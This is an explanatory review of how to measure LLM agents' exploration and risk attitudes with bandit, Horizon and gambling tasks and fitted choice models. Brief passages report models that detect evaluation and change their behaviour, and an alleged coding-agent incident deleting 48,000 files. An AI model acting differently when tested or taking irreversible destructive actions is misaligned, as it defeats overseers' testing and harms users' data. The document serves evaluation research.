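# Measuring how context shifts the exploration and risk dispositions of AI agents

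## What exploration, risk and context mean for an AI agent

Exploration and risk attitude are tendencies that people show when they have to choose without knowing the outcome. Psychologists and economists have long measured both in people, mostly with small gambling games on a computer. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models, and the results now matter in practice because these models work as agents. Here, an agent is a language model that makes a sequence of choices and sees their outcomes, with or without tools and memory.

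An agent that deploys new versions of a web service might have a script that usually works and a newer, untested one that may be faster and more reliable or may take the service down. Running the familiar script is exploitation, because the agent uses what it already knows. Running the new one is exploration, because the agent gives up a fairly dependable result to learn something it can use in later deployments. If the new script is better, the agent can keep using it, and if it is worse, the agent can go back after one spoiled deployment. The value of what it learns depends on how many deployments remain and how bad a failure would be. The choice between exploiting and exploring is called the exploration-exploitation tradeoff. Computer scientists have proposed many rules for balancing the two, but according to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*,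 no single rule resolves the tradeoff in every environment.

Risk is different from exploration, although people often conflate them in everyday speech. Suppose the agent had logs of ten thousand runs of a third script, which finished in half the usual time in 90% of runs and crashed in the other 10%. Another run would teach the agent almost nothing, but it would still be a gamble, and two agents with the same logs could reasonably disagree about whether to take it.

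### Three reasons for the same choice

Risk attitude is a preference for or against spread in payoffs when the agent knows the odds. Directed exploration means choosing an option because the agent knows little about it. Random exploration is variability in choice that does not depend on how much the agent knows about each option. These three can be indistinguishable in a single decision.

Score each deployment from 0 to 100. The old script has scored 60 on every one of fifty runs. The agent has by now tried the new script twice, and it scored 10 once and 100 once, an average of 55. Going by averages, the old script wins by five points. Here are three agents that run the new one anyway:

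- One agent takes the two results at face value, as an even gamble between 10 and 100, and prefers spread. Say it values a score x at x to the power 1.5. The sure 60 is then worth about 465, and the gamble is worth the average of 32 and 1,000, which is 516.
- Another agent is indifferent to spread but adds 8 points to any option it has tried only twice. For this agent the comparison is 63 against 60.
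- The last agent has neither leaning. Its choices follow the estimated scores only loosely, so that an option five points behind still gets picked about 38% of the time (a logistic rule with a slope of 0.1 per point gives this figure). This happened to be one of those times.

Small changes to the problem can distinguish these agents, even though the one choice can't. An experimenter can state the odds, leaving nothing to learn, or can keep the new script barely tried but reduce the spread of its results.

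| Why the agent runs the new script | Two runs: 10 and 100 | Even odds of 10 and 100, stated outright | Two runs: 54 and 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers spread | New script | New script | Old script |
| It adds a bonus for the unknown | New script | Old script | New script |
| Its choices are noisy | New script, 38% of the time | New script, 38% of the time | New script, 38% of the time |

Another useful change is to tell the agent that this is the last deployment. Information then has no later use, so an agent that explores to gain information should stop. An agent that still chooses the barely tried script must have some other reason. Real agents presumably mix these tendencies, so researchers fit choice models to long sequences of choices, with a separate parameter for each tendency: a utility curvature a for risk attitude, an uncertainty bonus φ for directed exploration and an inverse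 temperature β for noise.

### What people do, and how it came to be measured

People explore in both ways. In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, Wilson and colleagues (2014) had participants play games in which they could make either one choice or six in a row. With six choices, participants chose the more informative option more often, which is consistent with the argument about the last deployment. Their choices also became noisier. This is more surprising, because it suggests that people make their choices more variable when they have time to benefit from what they discover.

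Brain stimulation also suggests that directed and random exploration are separate tendencies. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit a region at the front of the brain, which reduced directed exploration but left random exploration unchanged.

A larger study, by Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, gave 985 people pairs of slot machines with the labels "stable" and "fluctuating". Participants leaned towards the fluctuating machine, the one they could be less sure about. The lean was small. In the first of the two experiments, moving the fluctuating machine from one side to the other changed choices by something like two percentage points when both machines looked equally good. People who reported more bodily symptoms of anxiety showed less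 of it. (On terms: Fan and colleagues keep the word "random" for noise that grows with total uncertainty and call noise that ignores uncertainty "undirected". Here random exploration means noise that ignores uncertainty.)

Games of this kind are called bandit tasks, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each option is an arm, and the player learns what reward an arm gives only by pulling it. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, computer scientists, economists and statisticians mostly used these tasks to design algorithms and analyse their regret, meaning the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Cognitive scientists used them to study how people behave. Psychiatrists adopted them because two patients can do equally badly for different reasons, and a fitted model can distinguish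 those reasons. Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, linked less directed exploration to greater anxiety and depression. Cathomas and colleagues (2021), in *Increased random exploration in schizophrenia is associated with inflammation*, found that patients with schizophrenia showed more random exploration when choosing among three slot machines whose payoffs drifted over time.

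Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to language models, fitting exploration parameters to several commercial models and to human data from the same tasks. They compared models with and without written-out reasoning but did not vary stakes or emotional context.

### When a tendency counts as a disposition

A fitted parameter describes the choices it was fitted to. If we call it a disposition, we also claim that the tendency is stable enough across repeated runs (complete episodes of a task) and across equivalent tasks to predict later choices.

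How much a person explores is fairly stable over time but mostly doesn't carry over from one task to another. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people five behavioural tasks and four questionnaires, and retested 254 of them a month later. How often a person switched arms in a bandit task correlated at 0.51 between the two sessions. But they did not find a general tendency to explore, as people who explored a lot in one task did not reliably do so in another. Risk-taking appears no more consistent. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. They put the reliability of behavioural measures, such as choices between lotteries, at 0.25, compared with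 0.61 for asking people how willing they are to take risks. The measures also agreed poorly with each other.

Dispositions are hard to establish even in humans, and language models add another problem. If the risky option in a test is always option B, a model that tends to answer "B" whatever the question will consistently look risk-seeking. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, checked for this in 56 models, using personality questionnaires and both questionnaires and tasks about risk. When a test's items were balanced so that a real preference and an answering habit pushed answers in opposite directions, the models' apparent consistency fell to about zero. The habit was stronger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the models lack dispositions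 or whether tests built for humans cannot detect them.

There is evidence on the other side. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, with thirty sessions of a hundred hands for each. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%. These gaps were larger than the variation between one model's own sessions, and four of the six models kept their style when they played against different models. This is good evidence that a model's style repeats, but weaker evidence that it transfers to other contexts, since every session used the same game and prompt template. The study also measured only how often models made particular plays. Entering many hands could reflect a preference for a wider spread of outcomes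 or an optimistic reading of one's cards, and these frequencies can't distinguish between them.

### Wording, stakes and emotion

Context means any part of the agent's input that leaves the payoffs and the information about them unchanged, or changes them only in a stated way. Researchers have varied three relevant kinds of context.

Wording is how the prompt describes the task, including whether the options are slot machines or server scripts, whether it uses "90% succeed" or "10% fail", and which option it lists first. Stakes are the size of the possible gains and losses, and the budget the agent has for absorbing losses. For example, the stakes are higher when a script deploys a hospital's booking system than when the same script deploys a hobby page. Emotional context is text that expresses or suggests a feeling without changing the problem, such as a message from a frightened manager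 placed above the same two scripts with the same track records.

A shift is the difference in a parameter between a changed context and a matched control. Not every shift is a fault. An agent that becomes more careful when a failure would do a hundred times as much damage is doing what most people would want. Rong and colleagues point out that a model whose play hardly changes as the stakes rise may be well calibrated, or it may be insensitive to a signal that should matter. When the context changes only through rewording, or through a manager's fright that carries no news about the scripts, the payoffs and the evidence stay the same, so the agent has no good reason to shift.

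Such a shift directly undermines testing. In the earlier example, the scripts averaged 60 and 55. If the agent adds a bonus of 2 points for the unknown under a plain test prompt, the new script scores 57, so the agent stays with the old one and the tester records the agent as cautious. In deployment, an anxious message in the prompt raises the bonus to 8. The new script now scores 63, so the agent runs it, untested, on the live service. Running the test a thousand more times would not have helped, because repetition only makes the estimate for the test prompt more precise, and the bonus is different in deployment.

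Context does shift other tendencies. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries or outcomes, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The surrounding task changed the models' answers far more than paraphrasing did. The rates at which the models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives elsewhere, changed by a median factor of 2.47. On questions about countries, all five models favoured the Global North more with the bare prompt than they did on average across the contexts, so the bare prompt was not a neutral midpoint. The study measured preferences rather than exploration or risk attitude, so it is a reason to check whether context shifts those too, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

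A model may also behave differently because it recognises a prompt as a test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly.

### Exploring too much and exploring too little

The worry about too much exploration is the older one in AI safety. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system has to try actions to learn which ones are rewarded. Amodei and colleagues (2016) included safe exploration in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because an exploring agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well, and in the real world some of those actions destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Standard methods at the time either occasionally chose a random action or treated untried actions optimistically, and neither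 included any way to avoid danger. Amodei and colleagues added that coherent exploration could do more harm than random actions, because a bad policy followed consistently may be more insidious. On that view, a high φ is not necessarily safer than a low β. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) uses the example of self-driving car companies, which gathered training data on public roads and put the people there at risk.

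Language-model agents face the same problem once they have tools. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out, there is no comparable safeguard for a file the agent has already deleted or a payment it has already made. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case involving the coding agent Claude Code. The number of lost files does not show whether an agent deleted them by trying something new or by making a mistake.

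*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses the term premature commitment for an agent that settles on one reading of its task early and so shuts out useful revision. This kind of under-exploration is hard to notice because nothing crashes and the work can look coherent even when it rests on a wrong first guess.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, produced the effect in a very small setting. An agent had to hand arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time, and it saw the running record of both. Over thirty runs of fifty rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to fix on one peer within the first few rounds and stay there, in many runs with the worse one. (The study counts choices. It fits no exploration parameters to them, and the newest of the three models dates from 2025.)

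An agent that tries each peer once and then sticks with whichever is ahead, choosing at random if they are tied, ends up with the worse peer 45% of the time. Here it loses only about five correct answers in fifty, but the loss grows with the gap between the options and the length of the job. Telling the agents to explore did not help much. In the larger experiments of Choi and colleagues, agents prompted to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that picked their peers at random.

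Addressing these two worries means moving the same parameters in opposite directions, so no value of φ or β is safe in itself, and much depends on where the agent explores. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on training agents to explore their surroundings, also calls for permission controls, monitoring and human oversight of high-stakes actions, since agents that get better at discovering tools may also use them in unexpected ways. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested letting an agent explore freely where even its worst action is recoverable, such as when a quadcopter is high enough above the ground for someone to correct its mistakes. For the deployment agent, that means running the new script on a disposable copy of the service first.

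## Choosing a task and putting it into words

To measure exploration or risk attitude, a tester needs a task in which these tendencies lead to different choices. Psychologists designed most of the candidate tasks, each to answer a particular question about people. To use one with a language model, the tester must also write it as text, and small decisions about the text can greatly change the result.

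### Bandits with fixed and drifting payoffs

The stationary two-armed bandit is the simplest candidate. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, a program draws each arm's mean payoff from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, then adds noise with a variance of 10 to every reward. The means stay fixed for all ten rounds of the game.

These settings make the better arm easy to find. The two means are typically about 11 points apart and the noise has a standard deviation of about 3, so pulling each arm once identifies the better one 90% of the time. As a result, agents' scores barely differ. People chose the arm with the higher average so far in 89% of rounds, the language models did so in 84% to 96%, and the gaps in total regret were roughly equal to the regret from one bad pull.

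The agent's choices also determine what evidence it gets. It mostly pulls the arm with the higher average so far, so the arm it has tried least usually has the lower average too. If it avoids that arm, it may be avoiding uncertainty or just the low average, and few of the recorded choices can distinguish the two.

The drifting four-armed bandit keeps exploration worthwhile for longer. The arms start with means of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and these means drift randomly for 300 rounds while tending back towards 50. Without the random steps, an arm's distance from 50 would halve about every 42 rounds. An arm that was poor in round 20 may be the best by round 120, and the agent can only find out by trying it again. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz simulated players with different parameters and found that directed exploration strongly increased earnings in this kind of task (*Model-based exploration is measurable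 across tasks but not linked to personality*, 2025).

The uncertainty bonus φ is harder to interpret here, though. Zhang et al., in their *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”*, fitted their choice model to UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to arms it has seldom tried and so should have a positive φ. Its φ was 1.4 in the two-armed task but about −10 in the drifting task. This is probably because UCB treats payoffs as fixed, while the choice model assumes that an agent becomes less sure of an arm the longer it goes without trying it. When UCB permanently drops a poor arm, the fitted φ is therefore strongly negative, as if UCB were avoiding uncertainty.

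The same could be true of language models. Their φ in the drifting task was negative in all eleven combinations of model and prompt, from about −2.5 to −10.5, compared with 0.9 for people. But the prompts for both tasks describe the machines as providing "uncertain rewards over time" and never mention that the payoffs in one task drift. A model that treated the payoffs as fixed would look averse to the unknown. A tester can rule this out by stating in the prompt that the payoffs change.

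### How the Horizon task isolates directed exploration

Wilson and colleagues gave people the Horizon task, a set of games designed to separate a slot machine's value from how much the player knows about it. In each game, the player faces two machines, and the program dictates the first four plays. These show either one machine once and the other three times, written [1 3], or each machine twice, written [2 2]. The player then makes one or six free choices. The main analysis uses only the first free choice, because until then players' preferences have not affected how much evidence they have seen.

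Suppose that after a [1 3] start, the lesser-known machine has a 25% chance of being 10 points better than the other and a 75% chance of being 10 points worse. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that one more play would reveal whether it is better or worse.

1. With one choice left, the player loses 5 points on average by trying the lesser-known machine and can't use what the play reveals.
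2. With six choices left, the first one still costs 5 points on average. But a quarter of the time the player discovers a machine that pays 10 points more on each of the five remaining choices, which is worth 12.5 points on average. Trying the machine now gains 7.5 points overall.
3. The evidence is identical in both games. If a player simply likes or dislikes the unknown, that preference (known as ambiguity preference) should affect the first choice equally in both. Subtracting one from the other removes it, and what remains is the player's response to the value of information.

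To put a number on this, researchers fit a curve to the first free choices:

P(lesser-known machine) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D + A)/σ))

Here D is the average the player has seen from the lesser-known machine minus the average from the other, A is an information bonus in points, and σ is decision noise, so 1/σ corresponds to the inverse temperature β. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (Warren, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) estimated the bonus from the indifference point. If a player chooses the lesser-known machine half the time when its average is 4 points lower, the bonus is 4.

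Directed exploration is the bonus in long games minus the bonus in short ones. An agent with a bonus of −3 in one-choice games and 4 in six-choice games therefore has a directed exploration of 7 points. It tends to avoid the unknown option when the information has no later use and to favor it when the information is useful. A tester who looked only at the six-choice games would report 4. The change in σ from short to long games, usually estimated from the [2 2] games, measures random exploration in the same way.

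The task works well on groups of people. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pooled data from 1,392 participants and confirmed both effects that Wilson and colleagues had found. They also checked whether the extra noise in long games was a pattern that the simple curve misses. Neural networks, which can capture much more complicated patterns, predicted 81% of first choices in short games and 73% in long ones. The simple curve's accuracy dropped by almost the same amount, so the extra variability seems to be largely random.

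It works less well when the payoffs give the player no reason to explore. In the two sets of payoffs that Witte and colleagues used, trying the lesser-known machine first never changed which machine looked better. In the set that Zajkowski and colleagues used, it improved the player's estimate in only 9.3% of the relevant games. An agent that correctly calculated the value of information would hardly explore with such payoffs, and a tester could mistake its good calculation for reluctance to explore. *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* describes a typical design, with a noise standard deviation of 8 and true gaps of 4 to 30 points between the machines. After one play of one machine and three of the other, the worse machine looks better a third of the time if the gap is 4 points, but almost never if it is 30. The player has much to learn only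 in games with small gaps, so it is worth simulating an ideal player before testing a real agent.

A positive difference also doesn't mean that the agent ever prefers the unknown. In Witte and colleagues' study, people avoided the lesser-known machine in short games and only stopped avoiding it in long ones, where their bonus was close to zero. A tester should therefore report the bonus for each game length as well as the difference.

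Scores that are differences between conditions are also noisy. Witte and colleagues gave the same people the Horizon task and two other bandit tasks. Over six weeks, the directed exploration score from the Horizon task had a retest reliability of 0.30, compared with about 0.51 for the other two tasks, and it correlated with the scores from those tasks at only 0.12 and 0.17. The version of the Horizon task they used was half the usual length and hid the record of past rewards, which may have made the score less reliable. A context shift in this score is a difference between two differences, so if each estimate is equally noisy, measuring it takes about four times as many games as measuring a shift in a parameter that comes from a single condition.

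Each game takes only one call to a language model. The tester can write the four dictated plays into the prompt, state how many choices remain and record the model's first choice, whereas one run of the drifting bandit takes 300 calls. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) tests GPT-3 on a text version of the task, and *CogBench* (2024) includes the task in a set of psychology experiments for language models. Both label a first choice as directed exploration if the model picks the machine it has seen less. But an agent that only compares averages will also pick that machine whenever its single result is higher than the other machine's average, so the label alone doesn't establish directed exploration. It becomes informative when the tester compares how often it applies in long and short games.

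### Decks of cards and stated odds

In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player makes 100 draws from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but carry penalties so large that the player loses money on them overall. The other two pay only $50 a draw, but the player gains money on them overall. According to *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), the task grew out of work on patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who could describe which options were dangerous but kept choosing badly.

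The task tests an important ability for agents, learning to give up an option that usually pays well but occasionally does a lot of damage. The score can't show why an agent fails, because one that keeps drawing from the $100 decks may learn slowly, prefer variable payoffs, give too little weight to losses or still be exploring, and each of these lowers it. The task is also famous, so a model's training data may include how to win it. Researchers sometimes change how the task looks. For example, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) replaces the decks with treasure chests, but the payoffs may still reveal which task it is.

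In described lotteries, by contrast, the prompt states every payoff and its probability. The tester can offer an even chance of 0 or 100 points against a sure amount, then vary the sure amount until the agent switches. A risk-neutral agent switches at 50. If an agent switches at 40 and values x points at x to the power a, then 40^a is half of 100^a, so its utility curvature a is about 0.76. This is the cleanest way to measure risk attitude, provided the tester offers each pair in both orders. It doesn't measure how the agent behaves when it has to discover the odds itself. Slot machine and poker games, which give the agent a budget it can lose, are better suited to questions about stakes.

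### Decisions hidden in the prompt

Prompts often begin by giving the model a role. Zhang et al. describe the model as "a real human agent" at a slot machine, while *DORA Explorer* (2026) describes it as "a bandit algorithm" pressing coloured buttons. A model that adopts its role might well explore differently in these two cases, so it is probably best to leave the role out when measuring the agent's own disposition.

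The next decision is how to present the history. Zhang and colleagues list every past round with its choice and reward. The prompt in *DORA Explorer* gives only the number of presses and the average reward for each button. Summaries like this save the model some arithmetic and keep the prompt short, but they discard information. A deployment script that scored 10 and 100 and one that scored 54 and 56 both become "tried twice, average 55". An agent that sees only this can't respond to spread, so the tester can't measure its risk attitude. If payoffs drift over time, an overall average also mixes old payoffs with current ones. Summaries are safest when each reward is a win or loss with fixed odds, since the count and the average then contain everything the agent needs.

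The names and order of the options affect which one a model chooses. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* reports that Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, chose a blue path over a red one 65% to 100% of the time, depending on the phrasing, and also favoured whichever option came first. Larger models may have weaker biases, but coloured buttons are common in bandit prompts. If the tester does not correct for such a bias, it can look like noise, or like perseveration, because the agent keeps choosing the same label regardless of the reward. It takes little effort to shuffle names and positions between runs and to record them so that the choice model can include a term for each. Neutral names are a better default because meaningful ones may themselves change exploration.

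Whether the model answers in one word or reasons first can make an even bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues ended one version of their prompt by forbidding any explanation and the other by inviting the model to think out loud. In the two-armed task, DeepSeek-V3's φ was −0.22 with the first version and 2.55 with the second. It went from slightly avoiding the unknown to seeking it more than twice as strongly as people, whose φ was about 1.1. GPT-4o-mini's φ rose only from −0.26 to 0.11. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, had no systematic effect, so the noise in a model's choices evidently comes mostly from other sources.

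### Memory is part of the agent

Over a long task, an agent's memory determines which of its past results it can use. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used several designs for the Iowa task. The basic prompt gives the agent its last choice, the result and its running total. Another design adds the full record of past rounds, and a third has the agent keep a short written memory, which it updates from the last three rounds. If a deck's large penalty comes once in ten draws, it will be absent from three rounds 73% of the time. An agent with this memory could therefore come to favour a losing deck even if it has no taste for risk.

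More history does not always lead to more exploration. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), agents chose which candidates to test next. Reasoning models avoided uncertain candidates, and an agent that also had a statistical tool behaved about halfway between them and statistical algorithms. The researchers then removed the record of past candidates from the prompt but left the tool, which could still learn from the same data. The agent now chose candidates about as uncertain as those chosen by Thompson sampling, an algorithm that explores by picking each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Seeing the raw results therefore seems to have kept the agent close to what it had already tried. The researchers measured the uncertainty of the chosen candidates but did not estimate a φ. Removing the record had a mixed effect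 on performance, as some datasets reward staying close to known candidates.

Removing raw results can also hurt performance. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), the search agent did worse on every task when it lost access to past observations, and this reduced performance more than losing its own written summary of its beliefs. The results may differ because the biochemical agent could still learn from the data through its tool. A fitted parameter describes a model together with its memory, so a tester who changes the memory should expect to measure the agent again.

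### An early search for a prompt that works

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, varied many of these decisions at once. In their main task, the model chose among five buttons in each of 100 rounds. Each choice gave a reward of 1 or 0, and the chance of getting 1 was 60% for the best button and 40% for the others. The prompt could present the task as pressing buttons or showing adverts, come with or without a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation, give raw or summarised history, ask for a single choice or a probability for each option, and allow or forbid written reasoning. These five choices, with two options each, make 32 designs. They tried these on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, though not every design on every model.

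Most designs failed because the model never chose the best button again after some early rounds, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure. More rounds don't help, since an agent that never presses a button can't learn that it is the best one. With the plainest prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs. When the prompt asked for probabilities, GPT-4 instead spread its choices almost evenly until the end.

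Only GPT-4 with the hint, a summarised history and written reasoning succeeded. The evidence that the summary was responsible is weak. With a summary but neither the hint nor the reasoning, GPT-4 chose the button with the best average so far in 99% of rounds, and in six of ten runs it never pressed the best button in the second half. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also replaced only the summary in the successful prompt with raw history. In runs of 200 rounds, the share with a suffix failure rose from 3% to 12%. With forty runs of each, that is about one run against five, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five if the format made no difference.

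The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023. It varied the context but reported only descriptive scores, so it can't show whether a prompt changed φ, β or both. Its measure of suffix failures is still useful because it detects lasting failures to explore, even in runs too short for total reward to reveal them.

### Testing exploring and exploiting separately

An agent can fail a bandit task because it doesn't explore or because it can't tell from its past results which arm is best. Harris and Slivkins tested these two abilities separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2026).

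In the simplest exploitation test, the model reads a finished history with the same number of results for each of five arms and must name the arm with the highest average. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly and tended to do worse when the history was longer or the top two averages were closer.

The harder tests add numbers on a screen that affect each button's reward, so the model has to learn how the numbers relate to rewards instead of comparing averages. With two buttons, two numbers and 4,000 past rounds, the history was too long for the models' prompts, so Harris and Slivkins shortened it by keeping similar cases or averaging over groups of them. GPT-4 then found the best button about 80% to 90% of the time when it answered directly, and about 60% to 85% when it reasoned first. With five buttons and five numbers, GPT-4o reached only about 60% with the best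 of these summaries. Linear regression, a basic statistical method, did better. It also beat every model on a text version in which the true relationship was not linear, although it was right only 70% of the time. Letting GPT-4 run code helped a lot on the small numerical task, but on the text version GPT-4o did worst when it could run code. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, so current agents may well do better.

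To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins had a model suggest a short list of options from a very large set, then ran a standard bandit algorithm on the list for 1,000 rounds. One task was to recommend films to each of 943 users from a catalogue of 1,682, with ratings scaled from 0 to 1. Ten suggestions from Mistral-7B earned 735 points in total, ten from Qwen-2.5 earned 672, and ten random films earned 570. GPT-4o also did well at proposing titles for scientific papers from their abstracts. With five suggestions for papers on general relativity, the average similarity to the real title was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for a method that picked titles of other papers on related subjects.

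This differs from the exploration that φ measures. The model makes its suggestions before seeing any payoffs, and only the algorithm tries them out. Good suggestions show that the model knows about films or physics, but they reveal little about whether it would choose an option because its payoff is uncertain.

The exploitation test is useful for measuring dispositions, however. An agent that misreads its own history will often choose the worse arm, and fitting a choice model will then give a low β, just as if the agent were exploring at random. Before fitting the model, a tester can give the agent finished histories of the same length and format as in the main task and ask which arm has the best average. If the agent often gets this wrong, β reflects its arithmetic errors as well as its exploration.

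| What the tester wants to know | Suitable task | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent accept spread when it knows the odds? | Described lotteries | Offer each pair in both orders |
| Does it seek information because it can use it later? | Horizon task, [1 3] games | Check that the payoffs make exploring worthwhile, and report both bonuses |
| Do its choices become noisier when more choices remain? | Horizon task, [2 2] games | The score is a difference, so it takes many games |
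| How do noise, the uncertainty bonus and repetition combine when payoffs are fixed? | Stationary two-armed bandit | Total scores hardly differ between agents |
| Does it go back to old options when payoffs change? | Drifting four-armed bandit | State the drift in the prompt, or a negative φ is ambiguous |
| Does it give up options that usually pay well but lose overall? | Iowa Gambling Task | A low score has several possible causes |
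| Does it abandon the best option for good? | Five-armed bandit with wins and losses, counting suffix failures | The count is descriptive and does not separate φ from β |
| Can it read its own record? | Finished histories, as in Harris and Slivkins | Match the length and format of the main task |
| Can it propose good options from a very large set? | Suggested shortlists, as in Harris and Slivkins | This tests knowledge more than disposition |

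## Fitting a choice model to an agent's choices

A finished run is a list of choices and rewards. To estimate an uncertainty bonus or an inverse temperature from that list, a tester needs a choice model, a formula that gives the probability of each option the agent could choose next, based on what it has seen so far. In a bandit task, the formula combines a learning rule, which turns past rewards into an estimate of each arm's value, with a choice rule, which turns those estimates into probabilities. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that the experimenter observes only the choices, never the estimates. The accuracy of the fitted parameters therefore depends on how well the assumed formula describes the agent.

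### Learning from rewards

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is the simplest learning rule in common use. After each reward, the estimate Q for the chosen arm moves part of the way towards that reward:

new Q = old Q + η × (reward − old Q)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If Q is 0, η is 0.3 and the arm gives a reward of 12, Q rises to 3.6. If the arm then gives a reward of 6, Q rises to about 4.3. A fixed η gives recent rewards the most weight. When η is 0.3, the latest reward has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%.

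This rule keeps no record of how sure the agent should be. A study that uses it alone can estimate η and β but not φ, because there is no uncertainty for the bonus to multiply. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a Kalman filter, which tracks both an estimate Q and a variance S². S is the uncertainty about the arm's average payoff, in points. After each reward, the filter calculates a gain κ and updates both numbers for the chosen arm:

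κ = S² / (S² + noise variance)

new Q = old Q + κ × (reward − old Q)

new S² = (1 − κ) × old S²

In their two-armed task, each arm starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, and the noise variance is 10. Suppose the first reward is 12. The gain is 100/110, or 0.91, so Q rises to 10.9 and the variance falls to 9.1. If the next reward from the same arm is 6, the gain is only 0.48, so Q drops to 8.6 and the variance falls to 4.8. The filter is thus a Rescorla-Wagner rule whose learning rate shrinks as evidence accumulates, and it gives every reward from an arm the same weight. Ostwald and colleagues derive a similar equivalence for a different two-armed task.

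When payoffs drift, the filter also adjusts Q and S for every arm between rounds. In the four-armed task, Q moves 1.64% of the way back to 50, and the variance becomes 0.9836² × S² + 2.8. If the agent stops pulling an arm, S rises and levels off at about 9.3 points. If it pulls an arm every round, the gain settles near 0.55 instead of shrinking towards zero. The formula works only with variances, but Zhang and colleagues print it with S where S² should be. Used as printed, it would make S for an unpulled arm approach 86 points.

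S depends on how often the agent pulled an arm, and in a drifting task on how recently, but not on the rewards the arm gave. In the earlier deployment example, the script that scored 10 and 100 and the script that scored 54 and 56 would have the same S. The tester also has to supply values for the noise and the drift. Zhang and colleagues used the true values, which their prompts did not state. So φ measures the agent's response to the uncertainty a well-informed learner would have, which may differ from the agent's own uncertainty.

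### From estimates to choices

The choice rule of Zhang and colleagues adds up three things for each arm and favours the arm with the highest total:

P(arm) ∝ exp{β[Q + φS + ρ·repeat]}

"Repeat" is 1 for the arm the agent chose last time and 0 for the others. The symbol ∝ means the tester calculates the right-hand side for every arm and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a softmax rule. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the arm with the highest total.

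In this example, one arm has Q = 5 and S = 2, and the other has Q = 3 and S = 6, so the agent is less sure about the worse arm. We leave perseveration out for now and set β to 0.3.

- With φ = 0.5, the totals are 5 + 1 and 3 + 3. They tie, so the agent picks each arm half the time.
- With φ = 0, the first arm leads by 2 points and the agent picks it 65% of the time.
- With φ = 0 and β = 0.1, the lead is the same but counts for less, and the agent picks the first arm 55% of the time.

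A single choice of the second arm is compatible with all of these. Repeating the same situation a thousand times would accurately measure how often the agent picks each arm, but many combinations of β and φ give the same percentage. An agent with β = 0.3 and φ = 0.33, for instance, also picks the first arm 55% of the time. To tell such combinations apart, the tester has to vary how uncertain the arms are relative to each other while keeping the averages at 5 and 3.

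| Agent | First arm better known (S = 2 and 6) | Equally known (S = 4 and 4) | Second arm better known (S = 6 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3, φ = 0.5 | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| β = 0.3, φ = 0.33 | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| β = 0.3, φ = 0 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| β = 0.1, φ = 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The percentages are how often the agent picks the first arm. The middle column depends only on β, and the change from left to right shows φ. Perseveration can hide this change. With φ = 0.5 and ρ = 2, an agent that has just pulled the first arm will pick it again 65% of the time even when it is the better-known arm, the same rate as an agent with no bonus. The data must therefore also include situations in which the agent last chose the worse arm.

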